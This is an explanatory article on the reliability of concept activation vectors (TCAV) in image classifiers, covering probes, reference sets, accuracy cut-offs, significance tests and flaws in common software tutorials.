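# Testing the reliability of concept activation vectors, and what excluding weak concepts does to an explanation

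## How concept vectors are built and where chance enters

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in the internal numbers of a neural network that represents a concept a person has chosen, such as "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* so that people could explain a classifier's behaviour in their own terms instead of in pixels. For example, to test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things, finds the direction that separates them from other pictures inside the network, and measures how the zebra score changes when the network's internal state shifts in that direction. Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used image classifiers and to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Schnoor,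 Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, describe how others have since used CAVs to trace how the chess program AlphaZero learned chess concepts during self-play.

The procedure returns a vector even when the examples share only a vague idea or nothing at all. Users therefore need a rule for deciding which vectors to trust and which concepts to leave out of an explanation, but researchers disagree about what that rule should be. Much of the disagreement stems from how the vector is computed.

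### Activations, layers and linear probes

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer computes new numbers from the output of the one before, and the last layer gives each class a logit, which is its score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The activations are the numbers that one layer computes for one input, and they can serve as the coordinates of a point. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a middle stage produces 14 × 14 × 1,024 numbers for each image and the final stage produces 7 × 7 × 2,048. Each image is therefore a point in a space of about 200,000 dimensions at the middle stage and about 100,000 at the final stage.

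A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains on these activations to predict a property of the input, while the network stays fixed. It is linear because it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and bases its prediction on that sum. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict the category of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The error on validation images fell from 94% at the earliest block they measured to 31% at the last, with almost no increases from one block to the next.

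A probe can be trained on any property that has labels, and a CAV comes from a probe whose label is a concept. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs can overfit so much that it matches even random labels, in which case its readings are meaningless.

### From striped pictures to a vector

The analyst first gathers a concept set, the examples that define the concept. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, uses 120 pictures of striped textures. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The examples can come from outside the network's training data, and the network doesn't need to have a "striped" class.

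Next comes a reference set for contrast, usually random. In the tutorial it consists of 120 random ImageNet photographs, distinct from both the striped pictures and the zebras. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations, which gives 240 labelled points. A linear classifier then looks for a flat boundary between the two groups:

w · a + b = 0

Here a is a point in activation space, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". Points where the sum is positive lie on the striped side. The vector w is normal (at a right angle) to the boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, it is the CAV, written v below. The separation is seldom perfect. According to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024), these classifiers typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy.

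There are three common ways to compute the vector. Logistic regression chooses weights that give the concept examples a high predicted probability of being "striped" and the reference examples a low one. A linear support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups, while penalizing points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Difference of means subtracts the average reference activation from the average concept activation, without fitting a boundary.

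The choice of method may matter less than it seems. Schnoor and colleagues proved that FastCAV, a recent method built for speed, produces a vector that points in the same direction as the difference of means. They also showed that when the concept and reference sets are the same size, the vector from ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) approaches that direction as the penalty grows.

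### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

A vector for "striped" does not yet connect stripes to zebras. For that, Kim and colleagues defined the sensitivity of an input x, the rate at which a class score changes when the input's activations move along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In this formula, f(x) stands for the activations of x at the chosen layer, and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit rises as each activation increases. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, Li explains the sign of the sensitivity geometrically. The sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees, and negative when the angle is larger.

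The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") summarises a whole class. It is the fraction of the class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

Suppose there are only two activations instead of 100,000, and that the striped pictures average (6, 5) and reference set A averages (3, 1). The difference of means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). For the first zebra, with gradient (2, 1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Another randomly drawn reference set, B, might average (3.2, 0.8). The difference would then be (2.8, 4.2) and the CAV roughly (0.55, 0.83), about three degrees away from the first.

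| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity with set A | Sensitivity with set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 4 | (1, −0.7) | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 5 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. With set A, zebra 4 counts as much as zebra 1, although its sensitivity is fifty times smaller. A slight turn of the vector is enough to change the sign of zebra 4's sensitivity.

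In the Captum tutorial, the score for stripes in zebra photographs barely changes between two random reference sets. The tutorial uses 50 photographs and three layers of GoogleNet, an older image classifier. One reference set gives a score of 1.00 at every layer, and the other gives 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98, a difference of one photograph at two of the layers. (The tutorial averages gradients along a path to each image instead of taking the plain gradient.) Scores for concepts with a weaker influence can vary more. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, where each run trains one CAV with one draw of the reference set and computes its score. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence, so the two runs would support different conclusions.

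### Encoded, or used?

The method produces two measurements. According to *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), the probe's accuracy in separating concept from non-concept examples shows whether the network encodes a concept, and the sensitivities show whether the network uses that concept for its prediction. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) similarly divides the task into finding how a model encodes a concept and then quantifying how the concept affects predictions.

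A probe can identify a concept accurately without showing whether the network uses that concept to predict a class. Nicolson and colleagues trained probes for "striped" at several layers of a ResNet-50 and found accuracies above 96% at every one. But the TCAV score at a late layer suggested that stripes had a positive influence on the classes tiger and leopard, while scores at earlier layers showed no sign of sensitivity. The contrast between layers was sharper in Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which the researcher decides what defines each class. Probes for the shapes were above 93% accurate throughout, yet for one class the TCAV scores indicated that the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

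Both words are also stronger than the measurements support. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, and the test error still fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. So a probe can succeed on activations that learning never shaped. "Used" is too strong because a sensitivity is a slope at one point. It gives the change in the logit if the activations moved along the CAV, and real images may never move them that way.

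### What can change the answer

Chance first enters when the analyst chooses the concept examples. Two collections of striped pictures may differ in colour, background or where the stripes appear in the frame, and the vector can pick up any of these differences. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which CAVs for the same concept, learned from different datasets, had low cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in rather different directions. Small sets make this worse, and concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concept images, have about 50 examples on average.

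The reference examples matter just as much. A different random draw gives a different vector, as in the toy case. Wenkmann and Garreau found that a larger reference set reduces this variation in the vector, but not always in the TCAV score. The kind of reference example also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained probes for clinical features of skin lesions in a melanoma classifier. The probes were 50 to 65% accurate when the reference examples were random images, and 60 to 75% accurate when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. A larger random sample would not remove that difference, because the two kinds of reference define different classification problems.

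A concept's score also depends on the layer used. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers with a value that is 1 when all the layers' scores fall on the same side of the average score for random vectors, and 0 when they split evenly. Across 6 classes and 16 concepts on ResNet-50, the mean was 0.868, but 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower. In those cases, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. The researchers suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept. If so, the disagreement is partly real, and averaging it away as noise would be a mistake.

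The choice of estimator seems to matter less. Wenkmann and Garreau report that different methods converge on very similar vectors, and that settings such as regularisation and optimiser mainly affect how much the vectors vary at a given sample size.

The model seed is the random number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. A CAV describes one trained network. Alain and Bengio point out that two separately trained instances of the same model may give their neurons entirely different roles, so a vector from one has no meaning in the other and must be recomputed. Repeated runs with new reference sets do not capture this variation. The theory in Schnoor and colleagues' α-TCAV paper, for instance, treats the network as fixed and the class inputs and the CAV as random. The class inputs also add some noise, since with 50 zebra photographs, each one accounts for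 0.02 of the score.

### Why random pictures force a test

Kim and colleagues noted the main pitfall, which is that a randomly chosen set of images "will still produce a CAV". Two different sets of images almost never have the same average activation, so the difference of means gives a direction even when the sets are random. A linear classifier has the same problem when the space has far more dimensions than there are examples. If 240 points in 100,000 dimensions are in general position, as measured activations normally are, some flat boundary separates them perfectly under any labelling, including a random one.

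A meaningless vector can also give a score far from neutral. In the toy case, suppose two sets of random pictures average (3, 1) and (2, 1), and the analyst labels the first as the concept. The CAV is (1, 0), and four of the five zebras have a positive sensitivity, so the score is 0.8, the same as for stripes with set A. Swapping the labels changes the score to 0.2. The average over many such pairs of equal size is 0.5, but a single pair can give a score far from that because the zebra gradients are similar, so their sensitivities to any given direction tend to have the same sign. The problem also occurs in real networks. Kim and colleagues found high scores for "dotted" on the zebra class at one layer of GoogleNet, and discarded them after a significance test over repeated runs.

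The null hypothesis is the claim that there is no real effect, for example that striped pictures are no more related to the zebra score than random pictures are. The null distribution is the spread of values that a vector's score takes when this claim is true. A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If 3 of 100 vectors from random pictures score at least as far from 0.5 as the striped vector does, the p-value is about 0.03. People often misread this as the probability that stripes are irrelevant.

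Analysts usually accept a concept when its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.05, the value in the Captum tutorial. With a valid test at that threshold, about one in twenty concepts that have no real relation to the class will still pass, and these are called false positives. Power is the probability that the test detects a real relation. When power is low, perhaps because there were few runs or the concept set was small, a failed test is poor evidence that the network does not use the concept.

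Running many tests at once makes false positives more likely, which is known as the multiple comparisons problem. Six classes and 16 concepts make 96 tests at a single layer, and if no concept mattered, about five would still be significant on average at a threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to roughly 0.0005. This keeps false positives rare but reduces statistical power, so more real concepts are excluded.

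A weak concept is one whose probe or score fails the chosen test of reliability, and an exclusion rule is the stated criterion for dropping it from the explanation. There are four main views on what the criterion should be. The first is that a concept should be dropped when its probe has low held-out accuracy, the share of examples not used in training that the probe classifies correctly. The second is that a concept should stay only if its TCAV scores over repeated runs differ significantly from what chance would give. The third is that there should be no cut-off, and every concept should be reported with a measure of how uncertain its score is. The fourth and most demanding is that decoding a concept proves little until the probe does better on it than on a control task, such as predicting random labels, and until deliberately changing the concept inside the network changes the output as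 expected.

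## The view that held-out accuracy should decide which concepts count

An analyst calls a vector "striped" because the examples on one side of the boundary had that label. The name is justified only if the boundary also separates striped from unstriped pictures that were not used to train the probe. Otherwise, the direction only separates one batch of photographs from another. The zebra score may still rise along that direction, even in every run, but that is not evidence about stripes. On this view, the analyst should test the probe on unseen examples first and compute TCAV scores only for the concepts that pass.

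*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) calls high concept accuracy necessary for interpreting a trained network through probes. The paper is mainly about bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Linear probes on ordinary networks recovered concepts less well. In one comparison, the average correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottleneck models. According to the paper, accuracy is also not sufficient, because a direction can predict a concept well without providing a way to change that concept alone inside the network.

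Checking held-out accuracy takes little compute once the activations are on disk. The check also doesn't involve the class under study, so an analyst who hopes to find that stripes matter to the model's zebra predictions gains little by adjusting it.

### Why training accuracy is worthless

In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), however they are labelled. A boundary has d weights, w, and one constant, b, so there are d + 1 numbers to choose. Requiring w · a + b to equal 1 for every concept example a and −1 for every reference example a gives one linear equation per example. With at most d + 1 examples in general position, these equations have a solution for any labelling. In a plane, a line can split the three corners of a triangle in every possible way, but it can't separate the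 four corners of a square when opposite corners share a label.

Thirty striped pictures and thirty reference pictures give 60 equations for about 100,000 weights, one for each activation at the final stage of ResNet-50. Even the last hidden layer of ResNet18, a smaller classifier, has 512 activations, enough for a linear boundary to generally separate up to 513 examples however they are labelled. Going somewhat past that limit doesn't help much, since half of all labellings are still separable with 2(d + 1) examples, where d is the number of activations. A penalty on large weights may hold training accuracy below 100%, but that accuracy still reflects the freedom of the boundary more than the concept.

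Held-out examples avoid the problem as long as the analyst doesn't use them to make any choice, including the choice of penalty. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, split their labelled photographs into 60% for training, 20% for tuning the settings and 20% for reporting results. In medical data, all of a patient's images should also go in the same part of the split. Otherwise a probe can score well by recognising patients whose other images it was trained on.

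### Cut-offs in published work

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, used an explicit accuracy cut-off. Their method takes an image that a network has misclassified and searches for a small set of concepts that would correct the prediction if they were added or removed by shifting the image's activations along CAVs. They began with 170 concepts, trained a linear support vector machine for each on the last hidden layer of ResNet18, and discarded every concept with validation accuracy below 0.7. This removed "awning" (0.66) and "mouse" (0.68) but kept "flag" and "bag", which both scored exactly 0.70.

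The only reason they give for the 0.7 cut-off is that it "works well empirically", but the choice affects which concepts are kept. On the accuracies they list, a cut-off of 0.75 would have removed 15 concepts, 0.80 would have removed 30 (including "bed" and "sofa"), and 0.90 would have removed 109.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) reused the same 170 concepts to turn a trained network into a bottleneck model. They measured each image's activations along a set of CAVs and fitted a simple classifier to the results. They describe no accuracy cut-off, and they trained each vector on 50 pairs of images, half as many as Abid and colleagues usually used. Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed a relative rule that keeps a concept only if it is easier to learn than the class it helps to explain.

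| Work | Concepts | Examples per concept | Rule | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abid and colleagues, everyday photographs | 170 | 100 with, 100 without | Discard if validation accuracy is below 0.7 | 2 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, everyday photographs | 170 | 50 pairs | No accuracy rule described | 0 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, bird species | 112 | 50 pairs | No accuracy rule described | 0 |
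| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, skin lesions | 8 | 50 pairs | No accuracy rule described | 0 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, scenes | Top 5 for each of 10 classes | More than 10 with the concept | Recommended: keep only if easier to learn than the class | 36 of 50, if applied |

Whether a concept passes a fixed cut-off also depends on how many examples the analyst collected. Abid and colleagues plotted validation accuracy against the number of training examples and found that most concepts rose above 0.7 with 100. But they had 25 pairs of images for most of their dermatology concepts, such as blur and dark skin colour, and only 10 for skin hair. A concept that fails with 25 pairs might pass with 100, in which case it failed because the analyst collected too few examples, not because of the network.

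Nicolson and colleagues concluded from their melanoma case that the choice of reference images can also substantially change what a CAV means. Whether a clinical feature passes an accuracy cut-off could therefore depend on the reference set.

A model's accuracy on its final task cannot replace a test of each concept, whether the set of concepts is large or small. Someone might defend having no cut-off by citing the bottleneck model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which used only eight lesion concepts and scored 0.947 at telling malignant from benign lesions, against 0.963 for the original network (chance is 0.5). But Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that random directions with no meaning can also give competitive accuracy. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if the activations fill only m dimensions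 of the space, then m or more random directions usually retain enough information to reconstruct them. A final classifier can then undo the projection and predict as the original network did. The result applies most directly to large sets such as the 170 general concepts, since eight random directions would normally lose much of the information.

### How precise a held-out accuracy is

Suppose a probe classifies 28 of 40 held-out examples correctly, which is 70%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that such a result leaves plausible. For an observed share p among n examples, its ends are

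(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 40 this gives 0.682 ± 0.137, or about 55% to 82%. The probe is very likely better than guessing, because a coin would get 28 or more right less than 1% of the time. But the data cannot distinguish a poor probe at 58% from a decent one at 80%.

| Correct | Observed accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
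|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | 65% to 74% |

Telling 70% accuracy from 60% takes more examples than most concept sets contain. With about 93 held-out examples, an observed accuracy of 70% is just enough to rule out a true accuracy of 60%. That is still too few for a reliable test, because a probe whose true accuracy is 70% will score below 70% about half the time. The analyst needs about 180 examples for an 80% chance of showing that such a probe beats 60%. Comparing two concepts, one at 70% and one at 60%, takes about 360 examples for each, because both estimates are uncertain.

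These figures matter for the two concepts that Abid and colleagues dropped. All but 20 of their 170 accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that they usually validated on about 50 images. If so, the probe for "mouse" got 34 right and the probe for "bag" got 35, and a difference of one image determined which concept stayed. With 50 images and a cut-off of 0.7, a probe with a true accuracy of 75% fails about one time in six, and a probe with a true accuracy of 65% passes more than one time in four. Discarding concepts based on such a noisy score also makes the surviving ones look better than they are.

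The Wilson interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling test images, with the probe held fixed. A new sample of training examples would give a different vector with a different true accuracy. Repeating the training and testing over several random splits shows some of that variation. However, the splits reuse the same images, so their results are not independent, and the spread between them cannot replace a larger test set.

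### Unequal groups and chance performance

So far, half the examples have shown the concept, so chance accuracy has been 50%. Many labelled collections are far less balanced. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 12% of the images in Pascal but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k, both collections of labelled photographs. A probe that always outputs "no dog" is therefore 88% accurate on Pascal and 99.5% accurate on ADE20k, and it would pass any cut-off in the table above.

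The same problem can arise when an analyst adds reference images to stabilize the vector, since random pictures are easier to collect than concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues caution that accuracy becomes misleading when one group is far larger than the other, because a classifier that always picks the larger group has an error that approaches zero.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the probe's accuracy on concept examples and its accuracy on reference examples. A probe that always answers "no" then scores 50%, whatever the mix. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also removes the decision threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen concept example a higher value than a randomly chosen reference example, so chance is again 0.5. AUC suits CAVs because the sensitivity uses only the direction v, not the constant b,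 so a vector can be useful even if the boundary is in the wrong place.

Neither measure shows how many of the images that a probe flags contain a rare concept. In a set of 10,000 images, of which 100 show a dog, a probe might find 80 of the dogs and wrongly flag 10% of the other images. Its balanced accuracy would be 85%, and its plain accuracy would be about 90%, lower than the 99% it would get by always answering "no". But it would have flagged 80 images with dogs and 990 without, so its precision, the share of flagged images that are correct, would be only 7.5%. This probe may be good enough for estimating an average direction, but if it were used to detect dogs in single images, most of its detections would be wrong.

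The analyst can also use a permutation test to estimate directly what accuracy a probe would reach by chance. The analyst shuffles the concept and reference labels among the examples, trains a new probe on the shuffled training set, scores it on the shuffled held-out set, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. To get the p-value, the analyst counts the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, adds one, and divides the total by 1,000. Because each repeat trains a new probe, the test accounts for sample size, the number of dimensions and class imbalance without a formula. If several images come from one patient, the shuffling must preserve that grouping, or the null distribution will be too narrow.

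Beating chance is a much lower bar than a cut-off of 0.7. With 1,000 balanced held-out examples, an accuracy of 54% is already significant at the 0.05 level, although such a probe is wrong almost half the time. A sensible rule on this view would therefore have two parts, a test against chance and a minimum accuracy whose confidence interval the analyst reports. (Control tasks, which belong to the fourth view, set a stricter baseline than shuffled labels do.)

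### When the concept is harder to learn than the class

An absolute cut-off takes no account of what the concept is supposed to explain. Someone who explains "bedroom" through "bed" assumes that the network recognises beds and judges bedrooms partly by them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the first half of that assumption. They trained linear probes for Broden concepts on the features of a ResNet18, and compared the results with how well a scene classifier recognised its own 365 classes. They then made the same comparison for birds, with parts and colours as the concepts and 200 species as the classes.

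The researchers measured the probes by normalised average precision. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each true example when all images are ranked by the probe's score. It is low for rare concepts even when the probe is good, so they normalised it by recomputing it as if every concept and class appeared in 1 in 365 images for scenes and 1 in 200 for birds.

| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
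|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird concepts and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The gap persisted among concepts that an explanation had used. For ten randomly chosen scenes, the researchers took the five concepts with the largest weights in an existing method that breaks a prediction down into concept vectors. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom" (43.3%), all five were harder, ranging from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. The researchers conclude that explanations should use only easily learnable concepts. Like the bottleneck paper, they call this condition necessary but not sufficient.

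The result is good evidence that explanations often name concepts that probes detect poorly, but weaker evidence that the network lacks those concepts. A random ranking would score about 0.3% on the scene measure, so a median of 7.6% is far above chance. The comparison between classes and concepts also isn't quite even, because a network learns its classes by adjusting all its weights on a large training set, while each concept is learned by a single linear probe, sometimes from little more than ten positive examples. The main probes used features from a network trained on ImageNet, not from the scene classifier, although the researchers saw no significant difference with features from a scene-trained network.

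As an exclusion rule, the relative standard would remove 36 of the 50 concepts in the sample, with some odd results. "Art gallery" would lose "drawing", "painting", "frame" and "sculpture" and keep only "binder", and "indoor store" would lose "shelf" and keep "shanties". In both cases, a person would find the discarded concepts more relevant. An easily learned concept can correlate with a class for reasons unrelated to how the network recognises that class.

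### Which images the held-out examples come from

Held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples, whereas the explanation concerns other images. Collections can differ in what they show under the same label. Pascal photographs labelled "bedroom", for example, tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while those in ADE20k show whole rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs on each collection for 32 concepts reasonably common in both. The mean AUC was 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, so both sets of vectors would pass a test on their own images. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, which means they were nearly at right angles. For "rock", the AUCs were 93% and 83%, and the similarity was slightly negative. Two vectors for the same concept can therefore both be accurate on held-out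 examples and still point in different directions, which matters because the sensitivities depend on the direction.

Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse this mismatch as covariate shift, in which the meaning of a concept stays the same but the images look different. Using a known result on transfer between datasets, they bound the probe's error on the task images by a sum of four terms:

error on task images ≤ error on concept images + ½ × divergence + sampling term + shared error

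The divergence measures how far apart the two collections lie in activation space. The sampling term shrinks as the collections grow, and the shared error is the combined error of the best single rule for both. The researchers treat the shared error as negligible if the concept means the same thing in both collections, so the divergence is the main quantity to check. An analyst can estimate it by training a classifier to tell concept images from task images. If the classifier separates them easily, high held-out accuracy on the concept images guarantees little about the probe's accuracy on the task images. Easy separation doesn't prove that the probe fails, though, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

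Abid and colleagues probably encountered this in their skin-disease experiment. Their method sometimes gave "water" or "ashcan" as the reason for a mistake on a photograph of skin. Both concepts had comfortably passed the cut-off on everyday photographs, at 98% and 88%. The researchers suspect that these vectors resemble skin textures missing from their set of concepts, and they leave practitioners to discard such suggestions. A more direct safeguard is to label a sample of the task images for the concept and measure held-out accuracy on them. By the arithmetic above, telling a 70% probe from a 60% one would take about 180 labelled images.

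## The view that a significance test over repeated runs should decide

A probe can be accurate on unseen images and still lead to an unstable explanation, because the TCAV score can change with each new draw of reference images. On this view, the analyst should repeat the whole calculation many times and keep a concept only if its scores differ from chance by more than the variation between runs can explain.

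### The original test

For each run, the analyst keeps the same striped pictures but draws a new batch of random ones. Kim and colleagues typically did 500 runs, on the reasoning that a meaningful concept should score consistently from run to run. They then applied a t-test, which compares how far an average lies from a fixed value with how uncertain the average is. The fixed value was 0.5, the neutral score:

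t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here m is the mean of the n scores and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. If 500 scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the denominator is about 0.0067, so t is about 30 and the p-value is practically zero. The test is two-sided, so a concept can also pass by consistently lowering the zebra score.

Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction for two tests (m = 2), so a concept needed a p-value below α/2, or 0.025 if α is 0.05. They showed only the results that passed.

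The paper describes the correction as controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the concepts that pass. Bonferroni actually controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of getting even one false positive. This is a stronger guarantee, because keeping that probability below 5% also keeps the expected share below 5%. The wording is a minor slip, but correcting for only two tests is harder to defend. The paper doesn't name the two hypotheses, and its charts cover many more. For golf balls, it tests three textures (lacelike, honeycombed and bumpy) at nine or more layers of GoogleNet, which makes at least 27 tests. If none of the textures had a real relation to golf balls and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed at 0.025 would be about 50%.

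### Random vectors as the baseline

Nicolson and colleagues used a later version of the test that replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with scores from random vectors. They trained 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same concept images and a different random set. For comparison, they trained CAVs that separate one random set from another, and computed TCAV scores for these too. A concept passed if the two groups of scores had different means according to Welch's t-test, with a p-value below 0.01:

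t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The subscript 1 marks the concept scores and 2 the random ones. Welch's version allows the two groups to have different spreads, which suits TCAV scores because a strong concept may score close to 1 in every run, while random vectors can score anywhere between 0 and 1.

Nicolson and colleagues call the mean of the random scores the null. They judge the direction of a concept's influence by whether its score is above or below the null. They report that the null is often very close to 0.5, the expected average over many pairs of random sets. It can be somewhat higher or lower when the number of pairs is limited.

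The choice of baseline can change whether a concept passes. Suppose 30 runs for a concept average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 30 random vectors average 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Against 0.5, the concept has a t of about 6.6 and passes. Against the random vectors, t is about 1.0 and the p-value is about 0.3, so it fails. Some of this change comes from the baseline mean rising from 0.50 to 0.57, but most comes from the spread of the random scores, which the test against 0.5 leaves out. That test can pass a concept whose scores are consistent across runs but no further from 0.5 than those of many random vectors. Even a fixed batch of random pictures can pass this way.

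Neither version works well at a layer followed only by linear steps. The gradient of the class logit at such a layer is the same for every image, so all images have the same sensitivity and each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. If every run scores 1, the standard deviation is zero and the original t formula divides by zero. Nicolson and colleagues left such layers out. Their main experiments also focused on CAVs with at least 90% test accuracy, which in effect combines the first view with the second.

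### What the software does

The official TCAV package uses a different test from the one in the original paper. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, compares a concept's scores with those of random concepts, as Nicolson and colleagues do, instead of with 0.5. The default threshold is 0.05, without a Bonferroni correction. When a concept fails, the function replaces its bar with an asterisk but still prints the score, the random mean and the p-value as text.

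The function uses a routine from SciPy, a scientific computing library. According to SciPy, this routine assumes by default that both groups have equal variances, so the package runs Student's t-test rather than Welch's. The difference matters most when the groups differ in both size and variance.

The user chooses the number of runs. The example in the instructions for Kim and colleagues' package sets the number of random experiments to 2, compared with 500 runs in the paper. With two runs in each group, even scores of 0.98 and 1.00 for stripes would not differ significantly from random scores of 0.3 and 0.7 (p ≈ 0.13).

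Captum users have to run the significance test themselves. According to Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the library's main TCAV function returns two scores, one based on the signs of the sensitivities and one on their size, but no p-value. Code for the test appears only in the tutorials. The image tutorial pairs the striped pictures with four random sets and labels the two groups of scores "Disjoint" if the p-value is below 0.05 and "Overlap" otherwise.

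| | Runs per concept | Comparison | Test | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Typically 500 | The fixed value 0.5 | One-sample t-test | α/2 |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 30 | Random-versus-random vectors | Welch's t-test | 0.01 |
| Official plotting function | Chosen by the user | Random concepts | Student's t-test | 0.05 |
| Captum, image tutorial | 4 | The random side of the same four vectors | Student's t-test | 0.05 |

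The comparison in the Captum tutorial has a flaw that is easy to miss. The "random" scores come from the same four classifiers as the striped scores. When a classifier has only two groups, the example code gives one group the weights w and the other −w. A striped score of 0.98 therefore comes with a random score of 0.02, and the second group of scores contains no new information. If the n striped scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the random scores have mean 1 − m and the same standard deviation, so the test computes

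t = (m − (1 − m)) / (s√(2/n)) = √2 × (m − 0.5) / (s/√n)

This is the original test against 0.5, except that the code counts every run twice, which inflates t by about 41%. For example, if four runs score 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.64, the one-sample test gives a p-value of about 0.08, and the tutorial's code gives about 0.01. The tutorial trains three random-versus-random vectors but plots them separately and never compares the striped scores with them.

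The stripes concept scores so high in the tutorial that the flaw probably makes no difference there. The flaw is more likely to matter for weaker concepts and small samples. A second Captum tutorial, on the sentiment of film reviews, applies the same test to a concept made of positive adjectives, with five sets of random lines from poems as the reference. It computes each TCAV score from only three sentences, so the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

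### The case for testing the score

The main advantage of this view is that the analyst tests the explanation as well as the probe, because each run repeats every step from the reference pictures to the final score. In the zebra example, after Kim and colleagues removed the vectors that failed, "striped" consistently ranked as the most important concept among those that remained.

The test also needs no ground truth. Nobody has a list of the concepts that an image classifier uses, so an analyst usually cannot check an explanation against the right answer, but random pictures for comparison are always available. This makes the approach useful well beyond CAVs. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes significance tests against random or naive baselines as a common way to verify explanations.

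Protection against chance is especially important when an explanation amounts to an accusation of bias. Kim and colleagues reported that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in the networks they studied, and that a racial concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball". A single run would be a poor basis for such a claim, because the result could be due to which reference pictures happened to be drawn.

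Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV in a setting where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each image. In one version of the dataset the caption always named the right class, and in the others they replaced it with a random word at a set rate, such as 30%. They trained four networks, each on a version with a different replacement rate. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or both.

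The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the object or the caption. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the object. They then trained one CAV on the pictures of each class and another on the captions, with the rest of the pixels shuffled. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image than on the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high throughout. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and the TCAV score for the image concept rose with it.

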